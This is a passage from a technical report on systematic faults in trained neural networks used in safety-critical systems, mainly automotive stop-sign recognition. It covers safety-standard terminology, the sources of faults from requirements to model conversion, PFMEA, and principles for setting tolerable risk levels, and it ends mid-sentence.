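# Systematic Faults in Neural Networks and the Assurance Methods That Limit Them

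## What is a systematic fault, and why does a trained network have them?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose malfunction can injure people, such as railway signals, emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and car brakes. Engineers in this field sort failures by their cause. Some failures happen because a part wears out or something disturbs it. Others happen because the design is wrong or incomplete. A defect of this second kind is called a systematic fault, and every copy of the product has it. Neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions, now perform safety-related tasks such as recognising road signs. They have systematic faults too, but these differ from the faults that engineers learned to find and remove in hand-written software.

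### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect in a system. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when something activates it. A failure occurs when the system stops doing its job. Suppose a car's software computes the average speed of the vehicles ahead by dividing the sum of their speeds by the number of vehicles, without checking whether that number is zero. The missing check is the fault. It has no effect while there are vehicles ahead, but when there are none, the division produces an invalid value, which is the error. If that value blocks a command to the brakes, the car has a failure.

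Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes this chain from an older model of dependable computing and applies it to trained networks. Terminology varies, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international glossary in which "error" can also mean the human mistake that introduced the fault. A fault can stay hidden for a while because other parts of the system compensate for it (*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, 2024).

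A random hardware failure has a physical cause, such as a charged particle striking a memory chip and flipping a stored bit. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses this example and quotes ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which describes random hardware errors as unpredictable in time but subject to a probability distribution. Engineers can't predict when a bit will flip in a given chip, but with enough chips in service they can measure how often it happens.

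A missing requirement causes a different kind of failure. If the designers of a level-crossing controller never considered a second train following closely behind the first, every controller of that type will raise the barrier too early whenever this happens, and replacing one with another of the same type won't fix the fault. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something comparable can eliminate it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, repeats this definition (Bureau of Indian Standards edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). According to the report, engineers worried mainly about random hardware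 failures when safety functions were purely hardware, and turned their attention to systematic ones as software took over.

### Why there is no faulty line to find

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, whose result depends on a large set of numbers called weights. To build a sign recogniser, developers collect photographs and label each one with the correct answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers match the labels well enough. After training, the developers usually freeze the weights so that they no longer change, and every vehicle receives the same set.

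The training examples take the place of the specification used in ordinary software. Burton considers it infeasible, for all but trivial applications, to specify the correct output for every possible input. A description of a road scene can list lanes, signs and weather, but not every possible combination of pixels. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) at the car supplier Bosch describe these combinations as practically infinite.

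This is also the basic reason why a trained network has faults. The examples are finite and the possible inputs are not. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training to drawing a boundary between two clouds of points. There is empty space between the clouds, many different boundaries separate them equally well, and the training data alone cannot determine which boundary is right for points that nobody has collected yet. Training settles on one of them. Wherever it departs from the true boundary, the network gives wrong answers, and it will go on giving them. (The ways in which data, labels and training choices cause such departures are the matter of the next section.)

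When hand-written code misses a stop sign, an engineer can step through the program to find the faulty line. A network can miss the sign even though all its multiplications and additions are correct, because the defect lies in the combined effect of the weights, and no single weight represents "partly covered signs". ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains how this affects testing. Testers normally design some tests from the structure of the problem and others from the structure of the program, and these structures roughly correspond in ordinary software but not in most learned models. Repair is difficult for a similar reason. If developers add photographs to deal with one risk, the new data can also disturb behaviour that dealt with another, and nobody can test the effect of each remedy in isolation.

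### A deterministic fault with a failure rate

If a frozen network trained to detect stop signs misses a sign half hidden behind a branch, it will miss that sign every time it receives exactly the same image, in every car that uses the same weights.

Whether the car passes a sign hidden in just this way, though, depends on the route, the season and how recently anyone trimmed the trees. Suppose one stop sign in 500 on the car's usual roads looks like this, and the network reads all the others correctly. Over the long run, the network then misses one sign in 500, a probability of 0.002 per sign, even though it is certain to miss any sign that looks like this. The same network, with the same fault, might miss only one in 10,000 in a town where the trees are trimmed more often.

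Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the general formula for a frozen, deterministic program:

p = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x))

Here x ranges over all inputs the system may receive, and f(x) is the program's response to x. O equals 1 if that response is a dangerous failure and 0 if it is not. P(x) is the probability that x is the next input in actual use. The values of O are fixed once the developers freeze the program, so all the randomness in the formula comes from P. The assessor, however, is uncertain both about which inputs make the program fail and about which inputs will occur. The formula assumes that the configuration stays the same and that someone can judge correctly whether a response was a failure.

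A count of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each became active, on average, about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that becomes active every five years lowers it by 0.2.

People objected to assigning software a probability of failure long before anyone did so for neural networks. A participant quoted in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) remembers experts who held that software fails deterministically, because a human mistake put the fault in the code, and contractors who said that their software did not fail. The participant answered that someone who knew everything would need no probability, but that the space of inputs is so large that one can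 treat failures as a random process.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue for setting numerical failure targets for learned components, also using a stop-sign recogniser as their example. They accept that the same input in the same state always yields the same output. But some systematic faults will remain in any real product, and these add to the failure rate of the whole safety function, whether or not anyone has estimated their share. In learned components, they argue, remaining faults are likely and good techniques exist for estimating how often they become active. They therefore require the probability that their recogniser misses a stop sign without raising a warning to stay below 0.002.

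The meaning of such a number depends on what one counts. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and uses the number of signs a car passes over that distance to derive a permitted probability of missing any one sign. Because a car's camera sees each sign in many successive frames, the final requirement is that the network detect the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres. A branch that hides the sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next, so misses come in runs, and a network could reach 95% on average while missing a few particular signs in every frame. Burton lists both the average rate and a cap on successive errors as possible requirements on a network.

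The weak point of this construction is P, the distribution of inputs. Burton writes that nobody can characterise it perfectly for something as varied as road traffic, so every failure rate is an approximation.

### What kind of failure is a wrong answer?

Engineers disagree about whether the missed sign is a random or a systematic fault. Kläs and colleagues explain that existing standards set numerical targets for random faults but not for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. For software, they rely on disciplined ways of working instead. Under these standards, the missed sign therefore counts against a numerical target only if it is classified as random.

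Braband of the train builder Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland argue that most AI models are statistical models, that the software itself behaves randomly, and that its wrong answers should count toward the allowance for dangerous random failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that measures one value X for each object and answers "left" if X is at most z and "right" otherwise. If the values of "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong answer for such an object is 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If z is two standard deviations above the mean, this probability is about 2.3%.

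The calculation is sound, but the classifier in it is deterministic. A value above z gives "right" every time, and the chance comes from the objects, just as it came from the trees in the stop-sign example. Learning also involves randomness, because the classifier estimates m and σ from a sample, but that randomness ends once the developers freeze the result. The example supports putting a probability on wrong answers, but it does not make them random failures like a flipped bit. The same applies to the argument in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that all machine-learning models are "stochastic by nature" and hence subject to random errors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more careful, noting that people often describe the outputs of AI systems as probabilistic, "although the algorithm itself is deterministic".

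Khlaaf rejects the hardware view altogether, arguing that software failures are systematic, that those of learned models are even more so, and that measuring them as if they were random is "technically infeasible" and does not help to uncover the design problems behind them. The last point is a good one, because a failure rate of 0.002 does not show that branches are causing the failures. But "infeasible" is too strong, at least for a frozen network with a narrow task. Estimating p requires a fair sample of inputs and a reliable judgement of each answer, but it does not require assuming that components break at random. How small a p this method can establish is a separate and harder question, which belongs with testing.

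Many automotive engineers would call the missed sign a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, and they would not call it random. Functional insufficiency is the central term of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles even though nothing has broken. According to Simkin (2021), in slides for the International Telecommunication Union, the standard covers insufficiencies in the specification of what the vehicle should do, and in the specification or performance of its electrical and electronic parts. Abrecht and colleagues describe how an insufficiency can lead to a hazard. A network has a functional insufficiency, for example because its training data contained no signs of a certain design. A triggering condition, here the appearance of such a sign on the road, then causes a wrong output, called an output insufficiency, which may lead to hazardous behaviour. A wrong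 output is harmless if, for example, the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another one that also orders drivers to stop, because the car still stops.

The best argument for keeping this category separate is that "fault" suggests a departure from a specification, and nobody specified how the network should handle the half-hidden sign. Even the requirement in Hawkins permits misses in 5% of frames, so a network can miss a frame and still meet the requirement. The separation is also practical, because the checks that find faults in code, such as a division by zero, work well on the software that runs a network but, as Burton notes, are poorly suited to finding performance limits in the trained model.

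The IEC 61508 definition, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone violated a written requirement. It requires that the failure be linked deterministically to a cause, and that only a change to the design or something comparable can remove that cause. The half-hidden sign meets both conditions, since the same image always produces the same miss and retraining is a change to the design. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) raise the same question in *Assurance of System Safety* with a mobile robot that cannot stop early enough for moving obstacles, even though none of its components fails. They remark in a footnote that whether the robot has a systematic fault depends on whether one counts a missing feature as such a fault.

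The boundary is therefore partly a convention about which standard covers which faults. ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, yet *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that some faults could fall under either, depending on the safety analysis, such as a sensor losing calibration with age. Analysts can still separate the categories in a fault tree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system, with insufficient performance of the learned component as one basic event and random hardware failure as another.

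ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the two standards and extends both. It treats malfunctions of an AI system by adapting ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by building on ISO 21448. In its summary of the document, ISO (2024) names three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Applied to the stop sign, the division might look like this:

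| Category | How the car comes to miss the sign | What removes the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output insufficiency | The training photographs showed too few partly covered signs | Better data, a different network, or narrower conditions of use |
| Systematic error | The program that prepares the camera image cuts off its right edge | A correction to the code |
| Random hardware error | A particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights | Reloading the weights |

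The rest of this report is about output insufficiencies and systematic errors. Both meet the IEC 61508 definition, so the report uses "systematic fault" for the defects behind either one, and "functional insufficiency" where the difference matters. Random hardware errors are mentioned only for comparison.

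## Where do systematic faults enter a neural network?

Developers can introduce a fault into a network at any stage, from writing the first requirement to copying the finished file into the car. The stage matters because failures that look identical can need different remedies. The previous section mentioned signs whose design was missing from the training data. Abrecht and colleagues also describe a network that misses a stop sign because the scene contains a pattern designed to confuse it. More photographs would help with the unfamiliar design but not with the confusing pattern.

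### From root cause to hazard

The previous section described how a triggering condition causes an insufficiency to produce a wrong output. Burton's causal model also includes the root cause of the insufficiency, such as a gap in the training data, and what happens after the wrong output. Other software in the car checks the output, for instance against a second calculation, and may correct it. If the software doesn't correct it, the car does something unsafe.

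Suppose the labelling instructions for the training photographs omit partly covered signs, and most labellers leave such signs unmarked. The gap in the instructions is the root cause. The network learns to treat partly covered signs as background, which is the insufficiency. A branch across a sign is the triggering condition, and the network then fails to detect the sign. A check against the car's digital map could still prevent harm, but if the map is out of date, the car drives into the junction.

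*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. In a specification insufficiency, the description of safe behaviour is incomplete or wrong. In a performance insufficiency, the trained model falls short, for example by failing on unfamiliar inputs or reacting differently to two almost identical ones. Both can result from the complexity of the environment and the task, inaccurate or incomplete data, or the complexity of the model. Burton and Herd also count a badly chosen data set as a specification insufficiency, because the examples stand in for a written specification.

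Burton and Herd leave ordinary software bugs and hardware faults to a separate argument, but this division is hard to keep up in practice. A bug in the training program can leave the weights with a weakness that looks just like the result of poor data, even though developers install only the weights and the code that runs them in the car. Burton and Herd allow for this by asking for evidence that errors in the development tools do not cause insufficiencies that are hard to detect. They also concede that it is difficult to show which cause produced a given wrong output, so the model is more useful for deciding where to look for faults than for diagnosing a particular failure. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the environment as well as the system, so that developers can judge more rigorously whether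 their safety requirements are complete.

### Requirements and operating conditions

Burton uses "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement. It does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the network must detect, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, mentions a person in a wheelchair as a case that is easy to overlook. In ordinary software, programmers often discover that a requirement is vague when they have to decide what to write. Training does not force anyone to make that decision, because it produces a network from whatever examples are supplied. If nobody collected pictures of wheelchair users, the network may not recognise them.

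Burton and Herd suggest requiring the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. This simpler requirement avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian, but a car that treats all obstacles alike cannot anticipate that a pedestrian may step off the kerb.

Faults can next enter through the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use the example of a stop-sign recogniser whose ODD covers weather, lighting and sign size. They note that a realistic ODD would also include the sign's age and condition. If developers collect photographs according to the shorter list, they won't look for faded or rusty signs, although the car will encounter them. A longer list helps, but Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant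 property. They recommend recording in many real situations instead of on a test track, so that details nobody thought to specify enter the data by chance.

### Data and labels

Even when the ODD is well described, a data set can miss some combinations of conditions. For example, it may contain many rainy scenes and many night scenes but no rainy nights. Sahu and Carlan use a tool that checks which combinations occur in a data set and suggests others to collect. Someone still has to filter the suggestions, because some combinations, such as sun, snow and a rainbow, are hardly worth collecting.

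Training data can also be unbalanced. A detector may learn common objects well and rare ones badly because the data contains few examples of them. Matching the frequencies of real traffic does not solve this, since dangerous situations are rare there too. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent event with mild ones.

Wrong labels also cause faults. According to Burton and Herd, manual labelling can have a high error rate, and the errors may fall mostly on particular classes of input. Scattered errors partly cancel out in training, but the network learns consistent ones. For example, if labellers leave partly covered signs unmarked, the network learns to ignore such signs. If the same people label the test photographs in the same way, the errors distort the test results too.

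Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data. For example, a car's camera takes many nearly identical frames of each sign it passes. If developers shuffle all the frames and set aside a fifth of them for testing, most test frames will have a nearly identical frame in the training set. The network can then score well by remembering particular signs. Leakage doesn't necessarily cause new errors, but it makes existing ones harder to find. Developers can avoid this form of leakage by splitting the data by place or journey.

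### Architecture, loss function and training code

A network's architecture is the number and type of its layers and the connections between them. If the architecture is too simple for the task, the network misses relations that matter, and if it is too complex, the network can fit itself to noise. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about the problems they had encountered. One had expected to need at least four layers in each half of a network but found that half that number worked better.

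Better data cannot fix some architectural faults. A network that receives one frame at a time cannot measure whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still, however many frames it was trained on. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) describe such limitations as "nature", and those due to biased data, poor labels or too little training as "nurture". Developers can often fix "nurture" limitations with better data or training.

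The loss function tells the training algorithm how bad each wrong answer is. In the usual form, training minimises the average loss over n examples:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The average above gives every example the same weight. Safety engineers commonly define risk as frequency multiplied by severity, and Abrecht and colleagues note that this average captures only frequency.

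Suppose 1,000 test images include 10 pedestrians. Network A misses five of them and raises no false alarms, so it makes five errors. Network B misses one pedestrian and raises nine false alarms, so it makes ten. If all errors count equally, A looks better. If a missed pedestrian counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, A's weighted error is 100 and B's is 29, so B looks better. Developers can build such weights into the loss function, or get a similar effect by showing the network more examples of the severe cases. They need to choose the weight carefully because false alarms also cause harm. Pavlitska and colleagues list incorrect manoeuvres caused by false obstacles as a separate hazard, though one in which the driver may be able to regain control.

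Mistakes in the training code may produce no error message, in which case developers call them silent bugs. Another person interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded data with its channels, such as the colours of an image, in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

*torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reported bugs in programs that use PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks. Thirteen stopped the program with an error, six turned out to be questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. A check of the model before training could have found only three of the nine silent bugs. One of the other six was in a program that shuffled inputs and labels independently, so examples received the wrong labels. Such a check would also have missed 15 of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection. Both samples are small, but in each, most silent bugs were in the code around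 the model, such as the training loop and the data pipeline.

Training large networks on many processors at once creates more opportunities for error. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for this kind of training, and found three new ones in their latest stable releases. Nvidia confirmed all three. In one type of bug, an operation received data that was outdated, wrongly scaled or in the wrong layout, and training continued with worse results.

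### From the trained model to the car

A network rarely runs on the computer that trained it. Developers convert it to the format of the target device and often compress it, typically by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit whole numbers. In a simple version, each weight w becomes q = round(w/s), where s is a scale factor. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, then s is 0.01, and a weight of 0.384 becomes 38, which represents 0.38. The values that pass between layers can be rounded in the same way. The converter chooses their scale factors in advance by running a sample of inputs, called the calibration set, through the network and recording the range of values.

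Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four common tools, then compared the converted models' answers with the originals' on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every answer. Of the 14 main 8-bit conversions of image classifiers, ten failed an accuracy check, and the worst lost 84 percentage points. The other four kept their accuracy within one point of the original but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the answers.

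In the most affected of these four, accuracy fell by 0.15 points while about 320 answers changed. The conversion corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, the failure rate p from the previous section hardly changes, but some of the inputs that cause failures are different. A fleet of cars would therefore have new faults after an update that passed its accuracy test. Two conversions of the same network with the same tool disagreed on 3.4% of the answers when they were calibrated on different samples of 256 images.

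Where accuracy held up, conversion mostly changed answers on inputs where the original network's top two answers scored almost equally. Rane used this to build a check that needs only 200 training images, those with the narrowest margin between the top two answers. It flagged all 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of their answers and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. The study did not test driving systems, and it ran the phone software on ordinary processors, so the percentages may not apply to cars. It does show that testing the original network does not establish how the converted one will behave. Hardware can also change a network's answers. In work by Shin (2026) that Rane cites, one 8-bit model ran on seven classes of hardware and gave identical answers only where two devices shared the same low-level integer code.

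Compilers, which rewrite a network into faster code, also introduce faults. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, searched two years of reports about PyTorch's compiler and, from 2,542 candidates, confirmed 116 bugs that made compiled models give wrong results without warning. One model should have returned the next number from a stored list each time it ran, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. After compilation it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler reused an outdated version of the calculation. A test that ran the model only once would have missed the error. One such bug affected training and kept a large language model from learning properly.

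The programs that run finished language models have similar problems. *Ekka* (2026) collected 70 reports of silent errors in such programs. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard tests.

The last source of faults is a mismatch between the training inputs and the inputs the network receives in service. As a camera ages, its pixel values can change even though the road looks the same to a person. The road can also change, for example when a new kind of vehicle appears. In these cases the network was adequate for its original inputs, and the fault lies in the assumption that the inputs would stay the same.

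### Applying PFMEA to training

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and trace the consequences. A process FMEA (PFMEA) does the same for the steps of a process. Clause 11.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends PFMEA for finding and eliminating sources of bias and limitation in pre-deployment training.

The clause begins with fault models, which are simplified descriptions of what can go wrong. To build one, analysts describe the system and its elements, then look for failure modes in each element. They can do this with guide words such as "no", "less" or "other than", as in the HAZOP method from the chemical industry. For machine learning, the report names four areas to cover: the data sets for training, validation and test, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the machine-learning and safety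 life cycles. It gives no completed worksheet. For the labelling fault described earlier, one row might look like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Process step | Labelling the training photographs |
| Purpose of the step | Mark every stop sign that a driver could recognise |
| Failure mode | Labellers leave partly covered signs unmarked |
| Root cause | The labelling instructions do not mention covered signs |
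| Effect on the network | It treats partly covered signs as background |
| Triggering condition | A branch hides half of a sign |
| Effect on the vehicle | The car does not stop at the junction |
| Severity | Possible fatal injury |
| Existing control | A second person labels 2% of the photographs again |
| Weakness of the control | Both people follow the same instructions |
| Action | Correct the instructions, relabel the affected photographs, and test covered signs separately |

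Filling in the row exposes a flaw that is otherwise easy to miss, because the second labeller would repeat the omission and the two sets of labels would agree. The analysis can do this before anyone has trained a network. However, it covers only the failure modes in the fault model, which is its main limit. ISO/IEC TR 5469 claims completeness only at the fault model's level of abstraction, so analysts can go through every step and still miss covered signs if nobody thinks of them. Burton therefore pairs this forward analysis with a backward one, which starts from a failure found in testing and looks for its cause.

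FMEA worksheets usually also score how likely each failure mode is. For training, these scores are largely guesswork because there is little data on how often developers make each mistake.

### What bug reports leave out

The largest collections of such mistakes come from public bug reports. Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, read 2,716 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 500 corrections on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering five libraries. They found 415 bugs in the posts and 555 in the corrections. About 32% of the bugs arose in preparing data, 27% in training and 23% in choosing a model. On average, more than 66% crashed the program.

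Crashes are the least worrying outcome for safety because a program that stops during training produces no network. Silent bugs are harder to count because someone must first notice that a result is wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no general check can detect these wrong results, because what counts as correct depends on the operation, the data and the context.

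Humbatova and colleagues provide evidence of how much depends on where one looks. They examined 1,059 forum posts, GitHub reports and corrections, and found 149 that concerned faults specific to neural networks. Their 20 interviews yielded another 226 mentions. From the combined 375 they built a taxonomy with 92 specific types of fault, 27 of which came only from the interviews. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had experienced 13 of the 15 groups of faults they were asked about. Later work, such as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), still uses the taxonomy as its reference list. The two kinds of source give very different pictures:

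| Type of fault | Mentions in posts and on GitHub | Mentions in interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data arrays of the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of a library function | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preparation of the data | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |

Public reports alone make data shortages and wrong labels look like rare causes of trouble, because developers have little reason to ask a forum about them. A forum can help when a program rejects their data, but it cannot supply missing photographs or correct thousands of labels.

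The newer studies also filter their reports. Li and colleagues excluded 93 reports that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed and ten whose cause remained unclear, so the remaining 116 are reliable but incomplete. Five leading testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark. A new tool based on patterns in the known bugs then found 23 previously unreported ones. This proves that a widely used compiler still contained undetected bugs, but not how many. None of these studies can give the probability that a particular project contains a particular fault, because they do not count projects without one.

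These collections contain few faults from the earliest stages. None of the five main categories in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues covers safety requirements or operating conditions. Developers report programs that misbehave, but a network trained to an incomplete requirement can run exactly as they built it to, so they may not notice a fault to report.

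## What counts as an acceptable level, and who sets it?

Some faults will remain in any trained network, so someone has to decide how much risk to allow from them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current state of the art", so that level can fall as technology improves. Some documents use "acceptable" or "reasonable" instead of "tolerable". *Risk Management Core* (2023), which defines a vocabulary for automated driving, treats the three words as synonyms, and none of them specifies a numerical limit.

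### Four principles applied to one braking system

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists four principles for setting the level but does not recommend one. They can give different levels for the same product. Consider a car that brakes automatically when its camera and radar report an obstacle. Occasionally it brakes when nothing is there, and the car behind hits it. ISO 21448 uses this hazard in a worked example, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail. The figures below are invented. Suppose false braking by a new system causes one rear-end collision every 10 million km.

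*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) means that the manufacturer must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose a better camera would halve the collisions, preventing 0.01 per car over a life of 200,000 km. If the camera adds €10 to a car's price, preventing one collision costs €1,000, and the manufacturer should fit it. If the camera adds €2,000, preventing one costs €200,000, and the manufacturer can reasonably decline, since most of these collisions only dent a bumper.

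*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good", compares the new system with the one it replaces. If the old system caused one such collision every 20 million km, the new one fails. It might still pass if the comparison covers the whole braking system, because it may prevent more collisions than the old one did. GAMAB has no baseline for a function that no earlier machine performed.

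*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to it. The railway standard EN 50126 derives a limit of one death per 100,000 people per year. If each car carries one person for 10,000 km a year, and one collision in 1,000 kills that person, the limit corresponds to one collision per million km.

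*Positive risk balance* (PRB) requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. To set a limit on collisions caused by false braking, ISO 21448 suggests dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles drive 600 billion km and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, false braking must cause fewer than one collision every 2 million km. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this example as a positive risk balance, but point out that automatic braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevents half, the limit becomes one every 4 million km.

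| Principle | Collisions allowed from false braking | Does the new system pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALARP | No fixed limit | Only if the better camera is too expensive |
| GAMAB | One per 20 million km | No |
| MEM | One per 1 million km | Yes |
| PRB | One per 4 million km | Yes |

MEM is the most lenient here because it limits the risk to each person and ignores how many people share it. Ten million cars that only just met the MEM limit would cause 100,000 collisions and 100 deaths a year. Betschinske and colleagues mention another principle, "effectively no fleet incidents", which, as its name suggests, applies to the whole fleet. PRB counts the total, but it lets a benefit to one person offset harm to another. For example, the driver who gets hit from behind may never have owned a car with automatic braking. Even so, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*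 (2023) reports growing attention to PRB in automated driving and connects it with the German Ethics Commission's 2017 recommendations.

### The figures in the standards

Standards committees have already expressed tolerable risk in numbers for many kinds of equipment. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much they must reduce risk. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability of failing when needed. For functions that work continuously or that operators need often, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

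| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For cars, ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and whether the driver could prevent it. For ASIL D, the strictest, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. Software that could contribute to such a failure receives development assurance level (DAL)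 A, the highest of five.

Engineers check these figures by calculation, adding up the known failure rates of the hardware. The calculation leaves out systematic faults. For those, the standards prescribe development measures, such as reviews and tests, that become more demanding at higher levels. A program developed to SIL 3 has therefore gone through the measures for SIL 3, but nobody has measured its failure rate and found it to be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. (Whether such measures suit a neural network is the subject of the next section.)

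### Should a network have its own numerical target?

Kläs and colleagues want systematic faults counted in the failure rate of the whole safety function. Leaving out a network's systematic faults can change that rate greatly. If a car's electronics fail dangerously once in 100 million hours but its network misses one stop sign in 500, the hardware failure rate is almost useless for predicting how often the car will fail to stop.

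Kläs and colleagues derive the network's target either from PRB or from the figures in existing standards, which they trace back to MEM. They combine this target with ALARP because neither is enough alone. A network that misses one sign in 200 may be the best that current methods can produce and still be too dangerous to use. Conversely, an unreliable warning can be better than none, so a warning light for a minor hazard might have a very lenient target and meet it even if its developers left easy improvements undone. The ALARP argument relies on how carefully the developers built and analysed the network, while the numerical argument relies on tests and operational data.

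The opposing view is that nobody can credibly establish a software failure probability at the levels that matter. European guidance on aircraft certification leaves software out of the probability calculations on the grounds that assessing the number or kind of remaining errors is not feasible. Khlaaf's objection to measuring software failures as if they were random, described earlier, also supports this view. Testing alone would also take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours requires about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of driving in a single car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that applying the usual derivation for driver assistance to more automated vehicles produces a test requirement that nobody could meet.

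For the stop-sign recogniser, the same arithmetic requires only about 1,500 representative signs without a miss to support a failure probability below 0.002. (The section on testing explains the statistics and their conditions.) The objection is therefore convincing against a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for a network, but not against 0.002 per sign. Rejecting numerical targets altogether also leaves developers relying on measures whose effect on a network's failure rate is largely unknown. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that it cannot give detailed process or product requirements that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk, so each project has to make its own argument.

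On balance, Kläs and colleagues have the better argument, provided the rest of the system lets the network's target be modest enough to test.

### Dividing the target

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to calculate a car's total risk by multiplying, for each traffic scenario in the operational design domain (ODD), how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, and then adding the results. Any limit on total risk must be divided among the hazards, so each one is allowed only part of it.

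The next step is to convert a limit on harm into a limit on the behaviour that causes it. ISO 21448 does this with conditional probabilities, which Betschinske and colleagues write as:

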